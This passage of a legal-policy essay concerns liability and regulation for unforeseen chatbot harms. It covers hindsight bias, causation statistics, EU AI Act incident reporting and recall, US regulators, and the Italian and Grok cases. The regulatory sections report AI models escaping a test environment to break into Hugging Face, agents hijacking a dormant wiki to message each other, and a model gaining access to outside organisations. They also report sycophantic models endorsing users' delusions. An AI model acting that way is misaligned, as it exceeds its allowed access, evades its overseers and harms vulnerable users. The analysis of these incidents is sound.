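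The two groups of German judges did not differ significantly when Oeberst and Goeckenjan asked whether harm in general had been foreseeable. This may only mean that the question was too vague, as the researchers suggest. If the result holds up, it gives courts a reason to describe the foreseeable harm fairly broadly. More harms would count as foreseeable, but a judge could have reached the same conclusion before the accident.

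Oeberst and Goeckenjan doubt that thinking more carefully cures the bias. They think people reason hard about why the outcome happened, so they notice the facts that explain it and neglect the rest. If so, considering other ways events could have turned out would help judges more than spending longer on the case.

These experiments are most relevant to foreseeability and to the probability of harm in Hand's formula. They show much less about how a court would decide whether a chatbot caused an injury or whether a product departed from its intended design.

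### Juries that punish cost-benefit analysis

Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, found that jurors may punish a company for making the comparison that Hand's formula calls for. He gave almost 500 people eligible for jury service a case about a car accident. They were more likely to award punitive damages if the company had analysed the costs and benefits of a safety improvement before rejecting it, even if the analysis was sound. Companies that put a higher value on safety also faced larger awards, apparently because jurors used the company's figure as a starting point.

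Viscusi sees the same reaction in real trials. A six-year-old boy died after the rear door of a Chrysler minivan opened in a crash, and a jury awarded $250 million in punitive damages. By Chrysler's account, a stronger latch would have cost 50 cents per vehicle plus $100,000 for tooling. Viscusi suggests that jurors in such cases weigh the 50 cents against one child's death, when they should weigh the cost of improving every vehicle against the small chance of an accident in each.

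In a reply, *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, MacCoun points out that all of Viscusi's participants knew about the accident, so the experiment could not show the effect of knowing about it. Jurors may think it wrong to trade lives for money. If so, hiding the outcome from them would not remove that disagreement about values.

The two also disagree about whether judges do better than juries. Viscusi, in *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, found that jurors made their worst errors about unlikely but very costly accidents, and that state judges were less prone to error. This would matter for frontier AI, because some of its most feared harms are of that kind. But MacCoun cites Richard Lempert's argument that an earlier study by Viscusi and Reid Hastie showed roughly equal hindsight bias in judges and jurors, after allowing for differences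 in method. MacCoun adds that such studies tested jurors individually, and that groups are somewhat less susceptible to the bias.

Real trials also last longer than these experiments, and lawyers on each side challenge the other's account. As MacCoun says, simulations can show that a bias exists but not how large it is in real trials. Most claims settle, so the verdict lawyers expect from a jury may matter more than the verdicts juries actually reach.

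### What might reduce the bias

Warning jurors about hindsight does not seem to work. In the drawbridge experiment, the judge told some of the students to beware of hindsight and to imagine how events could have gone differently. Of these, 56 per cent held the city liable, compared with 58 per cent of those who heard no warning. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* likewise concludes that warnings have no discernible effect. Conklin (2022), in *I Knew It All Along*, is more hopeful about instructing jurors in advance. However, giving the warning earlier is unlikely to be enough, since the drawbridge judge gave part of it before the evidence.

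Experiments that reduced the bias had people explain why events might have turned out differently. Kamin and Rachlinski suggest a verdict form that requires jurors to write down such alternatives. In an AI case, jurors could list the other failures that staff might reasonably have worried about on launch day. MacCoun also cites some evidence that a defence lawyer's closing argument can reduce the bias.

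Courts often split a trial and decide liability before damages, but this has limited promise as a remedy for hindsight bias. Jurors still know that an accident happened, and keeping that from them would be very difficult. Earlier studies suggest that splitting the trial may lead juries to find defendants liable less often, but that could be because the jurors have heard less about the plaintiff's suffering.

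It would be easier to keep the outcome from an expert witness. Oeberst and Goeckenjan suggest giving the expert only the information the defendant had at the time. In an AI case, the expert could receive test results for several models and say which she would have released, without knowing which one had caused an injury. This would not work for a famous failure such as OpenAI's sycophantic update.

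The American rule against using later repairs to prove carelessness removes one source of hindsight bias, because a safety test added after an injury can make its earlier absence look inexcusable. But jurors still know about the injury. The rule may also help less when a judge decides the case alone. Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski, in *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?*, found that judges struggled to disregard information they were not supposed to use.

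The police-search results suggest that detailed rules may work better. Suppose a regulator required developers to hold back any model that endorsed a user's delusions in more than one in 1,000 test conversations. A jury would not have to estimate the original risk to check whether a developer had complied. The regulator might still choose a bad limit, but it would choose without knowing which accident would follow. Frontier AI has few settled rules or customs of this kind.

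A developer can make dated records without waiting for a regulator. Before launch, staff could write down the risks they considered, the probability they gave each and their reasons for going ahead. They should also keep the warnings about harms that never happened. A tester's complaint looks damning on its own, but less so alongside 199 others about problems that caused no harm.

Viscusi's findings give companies a reason not to keep such records. *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) argues that verdicts like the one against Chrysler probably helped to create the culture of silence at General Motors. In 2014 the company recalled millions of cars over defects, including faulty ignition switches that had caused at least 13 deaths. Staff had been told to avoid the word "defect", and the company's 315-page investigation report mentioned no safety studies of the switch.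 Viscusi wants legal protection for companies that analyse risks. It would be safer to bar punitive damages for merely analysing a risk than to keep the analysis from jurors, since it may be the best evidence that the company knew of the danger.

### Has the law already adapted?

Rachlinski argued in *A Positive Psychological Theory of Judging in Hindsight* (1998) that the law already makes allowances for hindsight bias. Courts don't accept later repairs as proof of fault, they review directors' business decisions leniently, and they sometimes rely on customs or regulations that existed before the accident. In other cases they let juries judge reasonableness in hindsight, which pushes negligence towards strict liability. Rachlinski thought this was tolerable because strict liability also gives people a reason to take care.

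One reply is that these rules have other purposes and leave large gaps. The rule on repairs exists partly to encourage repairs, and lenient review of directors does not help a developer when an injured stranger sues it. Wittlin observes in *Hindsight Evidence* that courts handle information about outcomes in a "scattershot fashion", so it is hard to see a consistent adaptation.

The comparison with strict liability is also imperfect, because a jury misled by hindsight finds a careful developer negligent and may then punish it.

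## How can one person's injury be traced to a release?

A developer owes nothing to someone whose injury would have happened anyway, however careless the release was. A claimant must prove factual causation, usually by showing that the injury would not have happened "but for" the defendant's wrong. Under strict liability, the claimant must still connect her injury to the defect.

In the English case *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital* (1969), three night watchmen came to a hospital vomiting after drinking tea. The doctor on duty did not examine them and sent word that they should go home and see their own doctors. One of them died of arsenic poisoning a few hours later. The judge held that the doctor had been careless, but the dead man's widow lost her claim because no treatment would have reached him in time.

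### What would have happened otherwise?

In a negligence claim, the cleaner must show that the careless part of the developer's conduct caused her injury, as Ramakrishnan explains. She can easily show that she would not have mixed the two products without the chatbot's advice, but that isn't enough. If the developer's carelessness was skipping a test, she must prove that the test would have revealed the flaw and that the developer would then have fixed the model or held it back.

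Tracing an injury to a release is harder because most chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a safe answer one day and a dangerous one the next. Even a carefully tested model might have given the cleaner the same bad answer. The version she used may also be out of service by the time she finds a lawyer.

Many claimants were already at risk. Carroll (2026), in *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt*, reports a claim against OpenAI by a man with bipolar disorder, who says that ChatGPT encouraged his manic thinking. Bipolar disorder can lead to mania and suicide attempts without any chatbot. His illness does not defeat the claim, because a defendant who makes an existing illness worse must pay for the added harm, but he has to prove that ChatGPT made his illness worse. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated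 by a chatbot*, a case report, describes the chatbot as one of several interacting factors in a patient's decline and not the main one. Such a factor could still satisfy the but-for test, since an injury can have several causes that were each necessary for it to happen.

There may also be several companies between the developer and the victim. Tran imagines a firm in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American company's open model. If the chatbot gives false advice, the error may come from the original training, the firm's changes to the model or the firm's instructions to it. Tran thinks the local firm's liability is relatively clear but the American developer's is unsettled. If both companies caused the injury, the court must also divide responsibility between them. *Acting with AI* (2026) considers this division the harder problem.

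### When courts accept weaker proof

American courts often relax the rules on causation for plaintiffs who could not otherwise meet them. For example, a plaintiff who sues over a missing warning would normally have to prove that she would have followed it, but many courts presume that she would have. Ramakrishnan calls this the heeding presumption.

In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), doctors at a naval hospital had prescribed a woman twice the maximum dose of a drug, and she developed a fatal lung disease. Her experts could link the disease to the drug, but it was harder to show that the ordinary dose would have been safe. Judge Guido Calabresi held that if an act is careless because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, jurors may infer that the carelessness caused it.

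This rule would help the cleaner connect a missing test to the bad answer. It would do less for the man with bipolar disorder, whose main difficulty is connecting the chatbot's answers to his suicide attempt. Ramakrishnan expects judges to be lenient about that connection too if the evidence of carelessness is strong, partly because juries usually decide carelessness and causation in a single verdict.

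### The arithmetic of a doubled risk

Where nobody can say what caused a particular injury, lawyers may turn to statistics. The relative risk (RR) is the risk with exposure divided by the risk without it. On certain assumptions, the chance that the exposure caused an exposed person's injury is

(RR − 1) / RR.

Suppose that a model has one million users, and that over a year it raises their risk of a serious injury from 2 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000. (These figures are invented.) There will be 300 injuries instead of 200. The relative risk is 1.5, so the chance that the model caused any one of them is

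(1.5 − 1) / 1.5 = 33%.

The model caused 100 of the 300 claimants' injuries, but a civil claimant normally has to show that the model more likely than not caused her own injury. If the statistics are the only evidence, each claimant can show only a one-in-three chance, so all 300 lose and the developer pays nothing.

If the risk rises to 5 in 10,000 instead, there are 500 injuries, and the chance is

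(2.5 − 1) / 2.5 = 60%.

All 500 claimants can now win, although 200 of them would have been hurt anyway.

Some American courts require evidence of a relative risk above two, the level above which an exposure is more likely than not to have caused a given person's injury. In 1995, after the Supreme Court sent *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* back to the Ninth Circuit, that court held that the plaintiffs, who blamed a morning-sickness drug for birth defects, needed evidence that the drug had more than doubled the risk. Other courts treat a doubled risk as useful evidence but do not require it.

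Insisting on it seems wrong, because individual claimants' risks can differ from the average. If the model in the first example adds 1 in 10,000 to everyone's risk, a claimant whose background risk was 0.5 in 10,000 has a 67 per cent chance of having been injured by it. For a claimant whose background risk was 10 in 10,000, the chance is 9 per cent. But a chatbot may be much more dangerous to people who are already ill, in which case an earlier illness could strengthen the claim.

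The formula also assumes that the model never prevents an injury. According to *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a research agenda from August 2026, a small proportion of users say an AI companion stopped them from attempting suicide. Suppose the model prevents 100 of the original 200 injuries and causes 200 new ones. The total is still 300, but the model has caused two-thirds of them rather than one-third. The formula therefore gives only a minimum, and injury totals alone are not enough to work out how much higher the true figure is.

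### Paying in proportion

Under proportional liability, each claimant would recover a share of their damages equal to the probability that the model caused their injury, instead of all or nothing. If every injury costs $1 million, the 300 claimants in the first example would each receive about $333,000, and the developer would pay $100 million in all. The 500 claimants in the second would each receive $600,000, for a total of $300 million. In both examples, the developer's total payment equals the damages from the injuries its model caused.

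Proportional liability still gives some of the money to the wrong people. In the first example, 200 claimants are compensated for injuries the model did not cause, while the 100 people it did injure get a third of what they lost. Proportional liability would also encourage claims from anyone with a small but measurable chance of being a victim, and every award would depend on a risk estimate that experts will dispute.

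Courts have adopted the idea mostly in medical cases. In *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), a Massachusetts doctor failed to diagnose stomach cancer in a man who then had a 37.5 per cent chance of survival. His family could not show that prompt treatment would probably have saved him, but the state's highest court upheld an award for the lost chance, set at 37.5 per cent of the damages for his death. The House of Lords rejected a similar claim in *Gregg v Scott* (2005).

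Market-share liability deals with a different uncertainty, where the claimant knows what kind of product hurt her but not who made it. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a woman blamed her cancer on DES, a drug her mother took in pregnancy. About 200 companies had sold it, and she could not tell whose pills her mother had taken. The California Supreme Court let her sue the makers of a substantial share of the market. Each would pay in proportion to its market share unless it proved it could not have made the pills.

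Chatbot users generally know which chatbot they used, but victims of a cyberattack carried out with an open model will often struggle to show which model the attacker used, as Ramakrishnan notes. The rule might help them. However, the makers of DES sold the same formula, while open models differ greatly in what they can do and how readily they refuse requests. A popular model could therefore be the least likely to have been used in the attack.

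### What research on chatbots and mental health can support

A court that wanted to use the formula would need a relative risk for a serious injury, and research has not yet supplied one.

The most worrying evidence comes from medical records. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports that researchers at Vanderbilt University searched the records of 215,712 mental health patients and found 28 with psychosis linked to chatbot use. In 64 per cent of those cases the chatbot had worsened existing symptoms, and it had rarely set off new ones. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a Danish search of nearly 54,000 patients' records that found 38 patients whom chatbots seemed to have harmed. Neither search shows how often similar patients got worse without a chatbot, and the Danish researchers say they have not documented a direct causal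 relationship.

Twenty-four of the 28 Vanderbilt cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. More than half of the period studied also came after the release, and chatbot use was growing quickly. Both would put more cases after the release even if GPT-4o had no effect. Lawyers will no doubt still cite the timing, because of GPT-4o's record of sycophancy.

Surveys cover far more people but seldom show which came first, the chatbot or the illness. Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, surveyed 20,847 people. Of those who used AI daily, 32.0 per cent had at least moderate depression, compared with 25.9 per cent of the others, a ratio of about 1.24. Even if AI use explained the whole difference, the formula would give only

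(1.24 − 1) / 1.24 = 19%.

Perlis and colleagues say their results are equally consistent with depression leading people to use AI. Some evidence supports this directly. In *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, another American survey, people with moderate to severe symptoms had 1.71 times the odds of using AI for mental health support. In a study of Chinese adolescents cited in the review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health.

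Following the same people over time helps with this problem. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Heavier use at the start had no significant direct link to later well-being, but it had a small indirect link, of 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations, through continued use. People who kept using chatbots heavily also spent less time with others. The 63 per cent who did not return may have fared better or worse than those who did.

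Randomised trials are better at isolating cause and effect. In the largest, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues adjusted a model to be warmer or colder and had 2,028 British adults talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. People given the warmer versions were sadder when the conversations ended, by about 6 points on a 100-point scale. But the effect on emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations, and on social health 0.04. In a three-week trial, *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, depressive symptoms fell among people given ChatGPT, compared with people given nothing.

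These trials show that a few weeks of ordinary use does little harm to the average adult, but they are far too small to detect rare, severe harm. By the usual sample-size formula, a trial would need about 61,000 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 2 to 5 cases per 10,000 people, and about 390,000 in each group to detect a rise from 2 to 3.

Developers are best placed to do this research. When a company rolls out an update over two days and withdraws it on the fourth day, the company can compare signs of crisis in millions of conversations from before, during and after the release.

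For now, population studies could not support a finding that a chatbot probably caused a particular person's injury, but that person's own conversations might. If a man with no history of illness begins to believe something only after a chatbot suggests it, repeats its phrases to his family and acts on its advice the same evening, a court could reasonably find causation without an estimate of relative risk.

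### Getting hold of the evidence

The developer usually holds most of the evidence. Chat logs record the model's replies and when the user received them, and version records identify the model, hidden instructions and filters used for each reply. Test results may show how often the model failed in similar conversations. Internal messages can be evidence of causation as well as carelessness, because they can show whether staff would have delayed the launch if a test had gone badly. When a developer has published a model's weights, any logs are probably on the user's own computer or held by the company that ran the model.

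American plaintiffs can obtain such material before trial through discovery. In federal courts, each side can demand anything relevant to a claim or defence, if it isn't privileged and the request is proportionate, and can question witnesses under oath. A company that expects a lawsuit must preserve relevant records. If it carelessly loses electronic records, the judge can order steps to repair the damage. The judge can tell jurors to presume that the lost records were unfavourable to the company only if it meant to keep them from the other side.

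Other users' conversations help measure how often a model fails, but disclosing them threatens those users' privacy. In November 2025, a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations, with identifying details removed, in its copyright litigation with *The New York Times*. An injured user could ask for a similar sample, though a judge might want a much smaller one.

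Courts in most EU countries have traditionally given claimants much less access to an opponent's files. Under Article 9 of the 2024 Product Liability Directive, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible can ask the court to order disclosure. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must consider trade secrets. The court can also require the company to present the evidence in an accessible and understandable way, which would be a significant help to a claimant who would otherwise receive several million lines of logs.

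Article 10 then eases the burden of proof. A court must presume that a product was defective if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to, if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. Once the claimant has established a defect, the court must presume that the defect caused the damage if the damage is of a kind typically consistent with it.

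A broader presumption applies in complicated cases, where the claimant faces excessive difficulty in proving defect or causation even after disclosure, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity. The claimant must still show that the defect or the causal link is likely. The recitals give the example of a claimant who would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

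The directive does not define "likely". If it means more than 50 per cent, the presumption adds little in countries where that is already the ordinary standard. It presumably means something less, but a claimant with the one-in-three chance from the first example would still struggle to show that causation was likely. The presumptions also apply only to product liability claims. The European Commission proposed similar help for negligence claims about AI in 2022 but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

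Claimants may not always need a presumption. In *W v Sanofi Pasteur* (2017), a man developed multiple sclerosis soon after a hepatitis B vaccination. Medical research had not established a link between the vaccine and the disease, but the Court of Justice held that under the old directive judges could still infer one from serious, specific and consistent evidence, such as the timing and the lack of family history. Judges could not treat a fixed list of such facts as automatic proof.

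### Experts and reruns

American courts ask experts whether chatbots can cause this type of injury and, separately, whether a chatbot caused this person's injury. A federal judge must exclude an expert's opinion unless it rests on sufficient facts and a reliable method. Because so little research is available, developers will probably challenge the plaintiffs' experts on both questions. *The Parallel Consultation*, a 2026 literature review, would help developers because it concludes that existing reports cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

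Doctors usually trace one person's injury by listing the plausible causes and ruling them out one by one. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a case in which this would be difficult. A 13-year-old girl arrived at hospital with delusions of grandeur, a fast pulse and a slight fever after a week of cold symptoms, confusion and no sleep. Her parents had found thousands of messages, going back three months, in which a chatbot suggested that she had supernatural powers. The messages may explain what her delusions were about, but an expert who blamed them for the psychosis itself would have to rule out a physical illness as the cause.

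Engineers can restore the model and replay the conversation up to the dangerous reply, an experiment that doctors cannot run with a patient. Suppose the original version endorses the user's delusion in 400 of 1,000 attempts, and the same model with the missing safeguard added does so in 100. The relative risk is four, so the formula gives a 75 per cent chance that the safeguard's absence caused the endorsement. Each rerun takes little compute, and because engineers count replies rather than injuries, they can use this method even when injuries are rare.

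For the result to be reliable, the expert needs the same version of the model, with the same hidden instructions, stored memories, filters and settings. Typing the old questions into today's chatbot tests a different product. A single rerun also proves very little, because the same system can give a dangerous answer the first time and a harmless one the second.

Reruns become less informative as the conversation goes on. If the safer version had challenged the man who thought his neighbours were poisoning him, his next message would have been different, and so would everything after it. He might have calmed down, or closed the app and driven off anyway. An expert could have another model play his part, but its replies would only be predictions of what he would have written. The jury would have to use his earlier messages, his medical history and testimony from people who knew him to judge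 how he would have reacted.

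## What can regulators do once a model is in use?

If a chatbot caused a third of the injuries that people blame on it, all of those people might lose in court, because none could show that it probably caused their own injury. A regulator can instead act on the pattern across all the injuries. It can also order a company to change a model that people are still using, whereas most injury claims win only compensation for past harm.

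A regulator's case usually starts with an incident report or a complaint. Officials then demand documents, test the model and reach a finding, and may then order a correction or impose a penalty. They can use some of these powers only if someone has broken a rule, but for others it is enough that the model is dangerous now. The latter are more useful against unforeseen harm because regulators cannot write a rule about a danger they have not thought of.

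### Reporting an incident nobody expected

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model "with systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models, to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Act's definition of a serious incident, quoted in DLA Piper (2025), covers a malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. The harm does not have to be foreseeable. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

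The Act sets no deadline in days, but most of the leading developers have signed a code of practice that does. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health.

The developer still has to connect the harm with its model, which is hardest when the effect is new. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With roughly 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people. Many of them were probably ill for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT, so OpenAI could not sensibly report every case. A new effect on vulnerable users could go unnoticed among these cases for months.

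Outsiders can fill part of this gap. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes new channels for complaints from the public, tips from developers' staff, and reports from companies that build products on someone else's model. But anyone making a complaint has to allege that a company broke the Act. A woman who knows only that her brother became deluded after months of using a chatbot would have to work out which rule the company might have broken.

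Incidents involving OpenAI's agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, show how unclear the reporting duty is. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack before it knew whose model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI told the AI Office about that incident but filed no formal report on another, known as RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The article adds that the Act does not make clear how serious an incident must be to require a report.

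In the third case, agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring and used it to send each other messages. OpenAI did report this, but a Commission spokesman would not say when (The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*). Hijacking an abandoned wiki does not clearly count as serious harm to property, but it is the sort of early warning a regulator would want.

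### From documents to an order

The AI Office could not enforce the duties on general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect. Developers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

The Office's first formal step is usually to demand documents. Article 91 lets the Commission ask for the records that the Act requires a developer to keep, and for anything else it needs to assess compliance. This power is for checking compliance, but the documents may reveal an effect that the rules do not mention. For example, a test report written to satisfy one requirement might contain a tester's note about something odd.

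Under Article 92, the Office can then evaluate the model itself. It may do so to check compliance if the documents are not enough. It may also do so to investigate systemic risks, even if it does not suspect a breach. A warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists can prompt a systemic-risk investigation.

The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how evaluations work. Evaluators can ask for as much access as the developer's own employees have, including the model's weights and the machines that run it. They can also make the developer switch off logging that would show what they are testing. Regulators have their greatest advantage over pre-launch testers at this stage, because evaluators can start from a harm that has already happened and look for the behaviour that led to it, instead of having to guess what might go wrong.

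Under Article 93, the Commission can then ask the developer to comply with certain duties. It can also ask for measures to reduce a risk if the evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk in the EU. And it can ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Elsewhere the Act defines withdrawal of an AI system as stopping its further supply, and recall as having copies already supplied returned or disabled. For a hosted chatbot, withdrawal and recall have much the same effect, but a developer cannot recall weights it has published.

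The Commission can fine a developer that ignores a request under Article 93. Before any request, the Office can hold talks with the developer. If the developer offers promises in those talks, the Commission can make them legally binding.

The power to ask for risk reduction is the most useful for unforeseen harm. The Act defines a systemic risk partly by its "actual or reasonably foreseeable" effects on health, safety, rights or society. An effect that has already occurred counts as actual, even if no one could have predicted it. But the effect must be able to spread at scale, so one cyclist's injury would not qualify, while a tendency to encourage delusions in every country where people use the chatbot might.

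Article 93 is less clear about when the Commission can demand a recall. It allows all three measures "where necessary and appropriate" but gives no separate test for the third. A developer that had broken no rule would surely argue that the Commission may ask it to reduce a risk but not to withdraw its model. The better reading is that the Commission can demand withdrawal if nothing milder would work, since its power to reduce risks would otherwise fail in the worst cases.

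The Commission's fastest power lets it keep a model off the market in urgent cases before opening formal proceedings, but only with prima facie evidence that the developer has infringed the Act. Its power to act on a serious risk alone is slower because an evaluation has to come first. In practice, the Commission could often allege a breach, since developers have a duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks. But a developer that had run state-of-the-art tests and found nothing would have a good answer to that allegation.

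The Commission can fine a developer only if the developer acted intentionally or negligently. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). The developer gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, and the Commission normally has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. If an update unexpectedly led a chatbot to encourage teenagers across the EU to skip meals, the Commission could ask the developer to correct it without showing that anyone had been careless. It could fine the developer only if the developer should have prevented the problem or then failed to do as the Commission asked.

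### The AI Office's first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). On 11 September, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes this as the first public mention of recall in connection with particular incidents. No fine or recall under the Act was known by early December.

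The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic concerned the attack on Hugging Face and an Anthropic model that had gained access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, says the Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. It also says legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents.

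They disagree because the models were in testing. The Act excludes models used for research or development before they reach the market, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance replies that one of the models in the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch, 2026) also considers that incident reportable but warns that future ones may not be. The developer's duty to assess systemic risks expressly includes risks that stem from a model's development, which supports a wider reading of the Act. But if every model in such an attack were unreleased, the developer could argue strongly that the Act did not apply, however dangerous the models were.

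The Office may also have too few people to evaluate many models. Agence Europe reported that 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation that the Office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

### What American regulators can do

No American agency has a general power to order a dangerous AI model off the market. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for each violation, including failing to report an incident or to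 follow its own published safety framework.

California's definition of a reportable incident is much narrower than the European one. It covers death or injury caused by a loss of control over a model or by tampering with or theft of its weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in certain ways. A catastrophe that nobody could have foreseen might therefore fall outside that category, though it could still count as a loss of control. The death of one teenager after months of conversations with a chatbot would probably not be reportable.

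New York's RAISE Act is similar. Its duties begin on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident and will face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Neither state's law lets officials withdraw a model because an incident has shown it to be dangerous.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, has a more flexible power. It can act against a practice as unfair if the practice passes three tests:

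- It causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers.
- Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves.
- Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh the injury.

The FTC can find a practice unfair even if the company did not foresee the injury. OpenAI's sycophantic update might easily have met the second test, that users could not reasonably have avoided the injury, because the company had not told them the model had changed. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair practice, but it can order the company to stop and seek penalties if the company disobeys. It can also demand information without suspecting anyone of a breach. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies to explain how they test chatbots that act as companions for children and teenagers.

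The FTC's order against Rytr shows that such a power may achieve little when the injury is still uncertain. Rytr sold a writing assistant with a feature for generating customer reviews. In September 2024, the FTC alleged that the feature invented details users had never supplied and that some users had generated thousands of reviews. It said that providing the feature was unfair and gave others the means to deceive shoppers. Rytr settled, and the final order that December barred it from selling any service dedicated to generating reviews.

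Two of the five commissioners had objected that the complaint did not show real harm. In December 2025, after a change of administration and about a year after the order was issued, the FTC set it aside. It concluded that the complaint had not met the legal requirements for a violation and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation. Neither Rytr's software nor the statute had changed in a way that explains the reversal. The commissioners who set the order aside wanted more proof than the possibility of misuse. Their reading of "likely to cause" is defensible, but under it the agency would often have to wait for people to get hurt before acting.

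State attorneys general can enforce their own consumer protection laws, many of which resemble the FTC's and allow fines for a first violation. They can also use criminal law, as Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, did in April 2026 when he opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI over the Florida State University shooting. CyberScoop's *Family of FSU shooting victim sues OpenAI Foundation for negligence* reports that he subpoenaed the company's policies and training materials on cooperating with the police and on users who might harm themselves or others. Such an investigation can uncover much about what the company knew. Criminal law is otherwise poorly suited to unforeseen harm, because most serious crimes require proof of a guilty state of mind.

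### Italy's case against ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, took the first major action against a general-purpose chatbot. On 20 March 2023 a software bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. Ten days later the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked their access to ChatGPT.

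The order relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. According to the Garante, OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no evident legal basis for training its models on that data and did not check users' ages. The Garante also objected that ChatGPT gave out false information about people, because the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate. The drafters of that requirement did not have chatbots in mind, but a rule this broad can apply to effects they never imagined, so it partly substitutes for a power based on risk.

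OpenAI restored the service on 28 April, after adding privacy notices, a way to object to the use of personal data in training, and a question about users' ages. The Garante did not penalise the company until November 2024, when it fined it €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue for the period. A court in Rome suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it a year later.

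The Garante's urgent order led to changes in the service within a month, while the fine came 19 months after the leak and was later overturned. By the time the fine was imposed, OpenAI had already replaced the version that Italians were using in March 2023 several times. For a product that changes this quickly, an early order is more useful than a late fine.

### The investigations of Grok

Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X began asking its built-in chatbot, Grok, to alter photographs of real women and children to show them in revealing clothes or sexual poses. Grok often did so and posted the results publicly. X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January and announced wider restrictions a few days later.

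Several regulators opened cases within weeks, each under a different legal test. California's attorney general began investigating on 14 January and two days later sent xAI, the company behind Grok, a letter demanding that it stop. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation of X under the Online Safety Act on 12 January. It later said that, because of how the Act applies to chatbots, it could not investigate the making of such images by the separate Grok app, although the same model could produce the same picture there as on X.

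The European Commission opened its investigation on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The law requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, and to reassess them before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The Commission was investigating whether X had done so for Grok. It had to prove only that X had failed to assess or mitigate the risk properly, not that X had expected these particular images. No final decision had been reported by early December.

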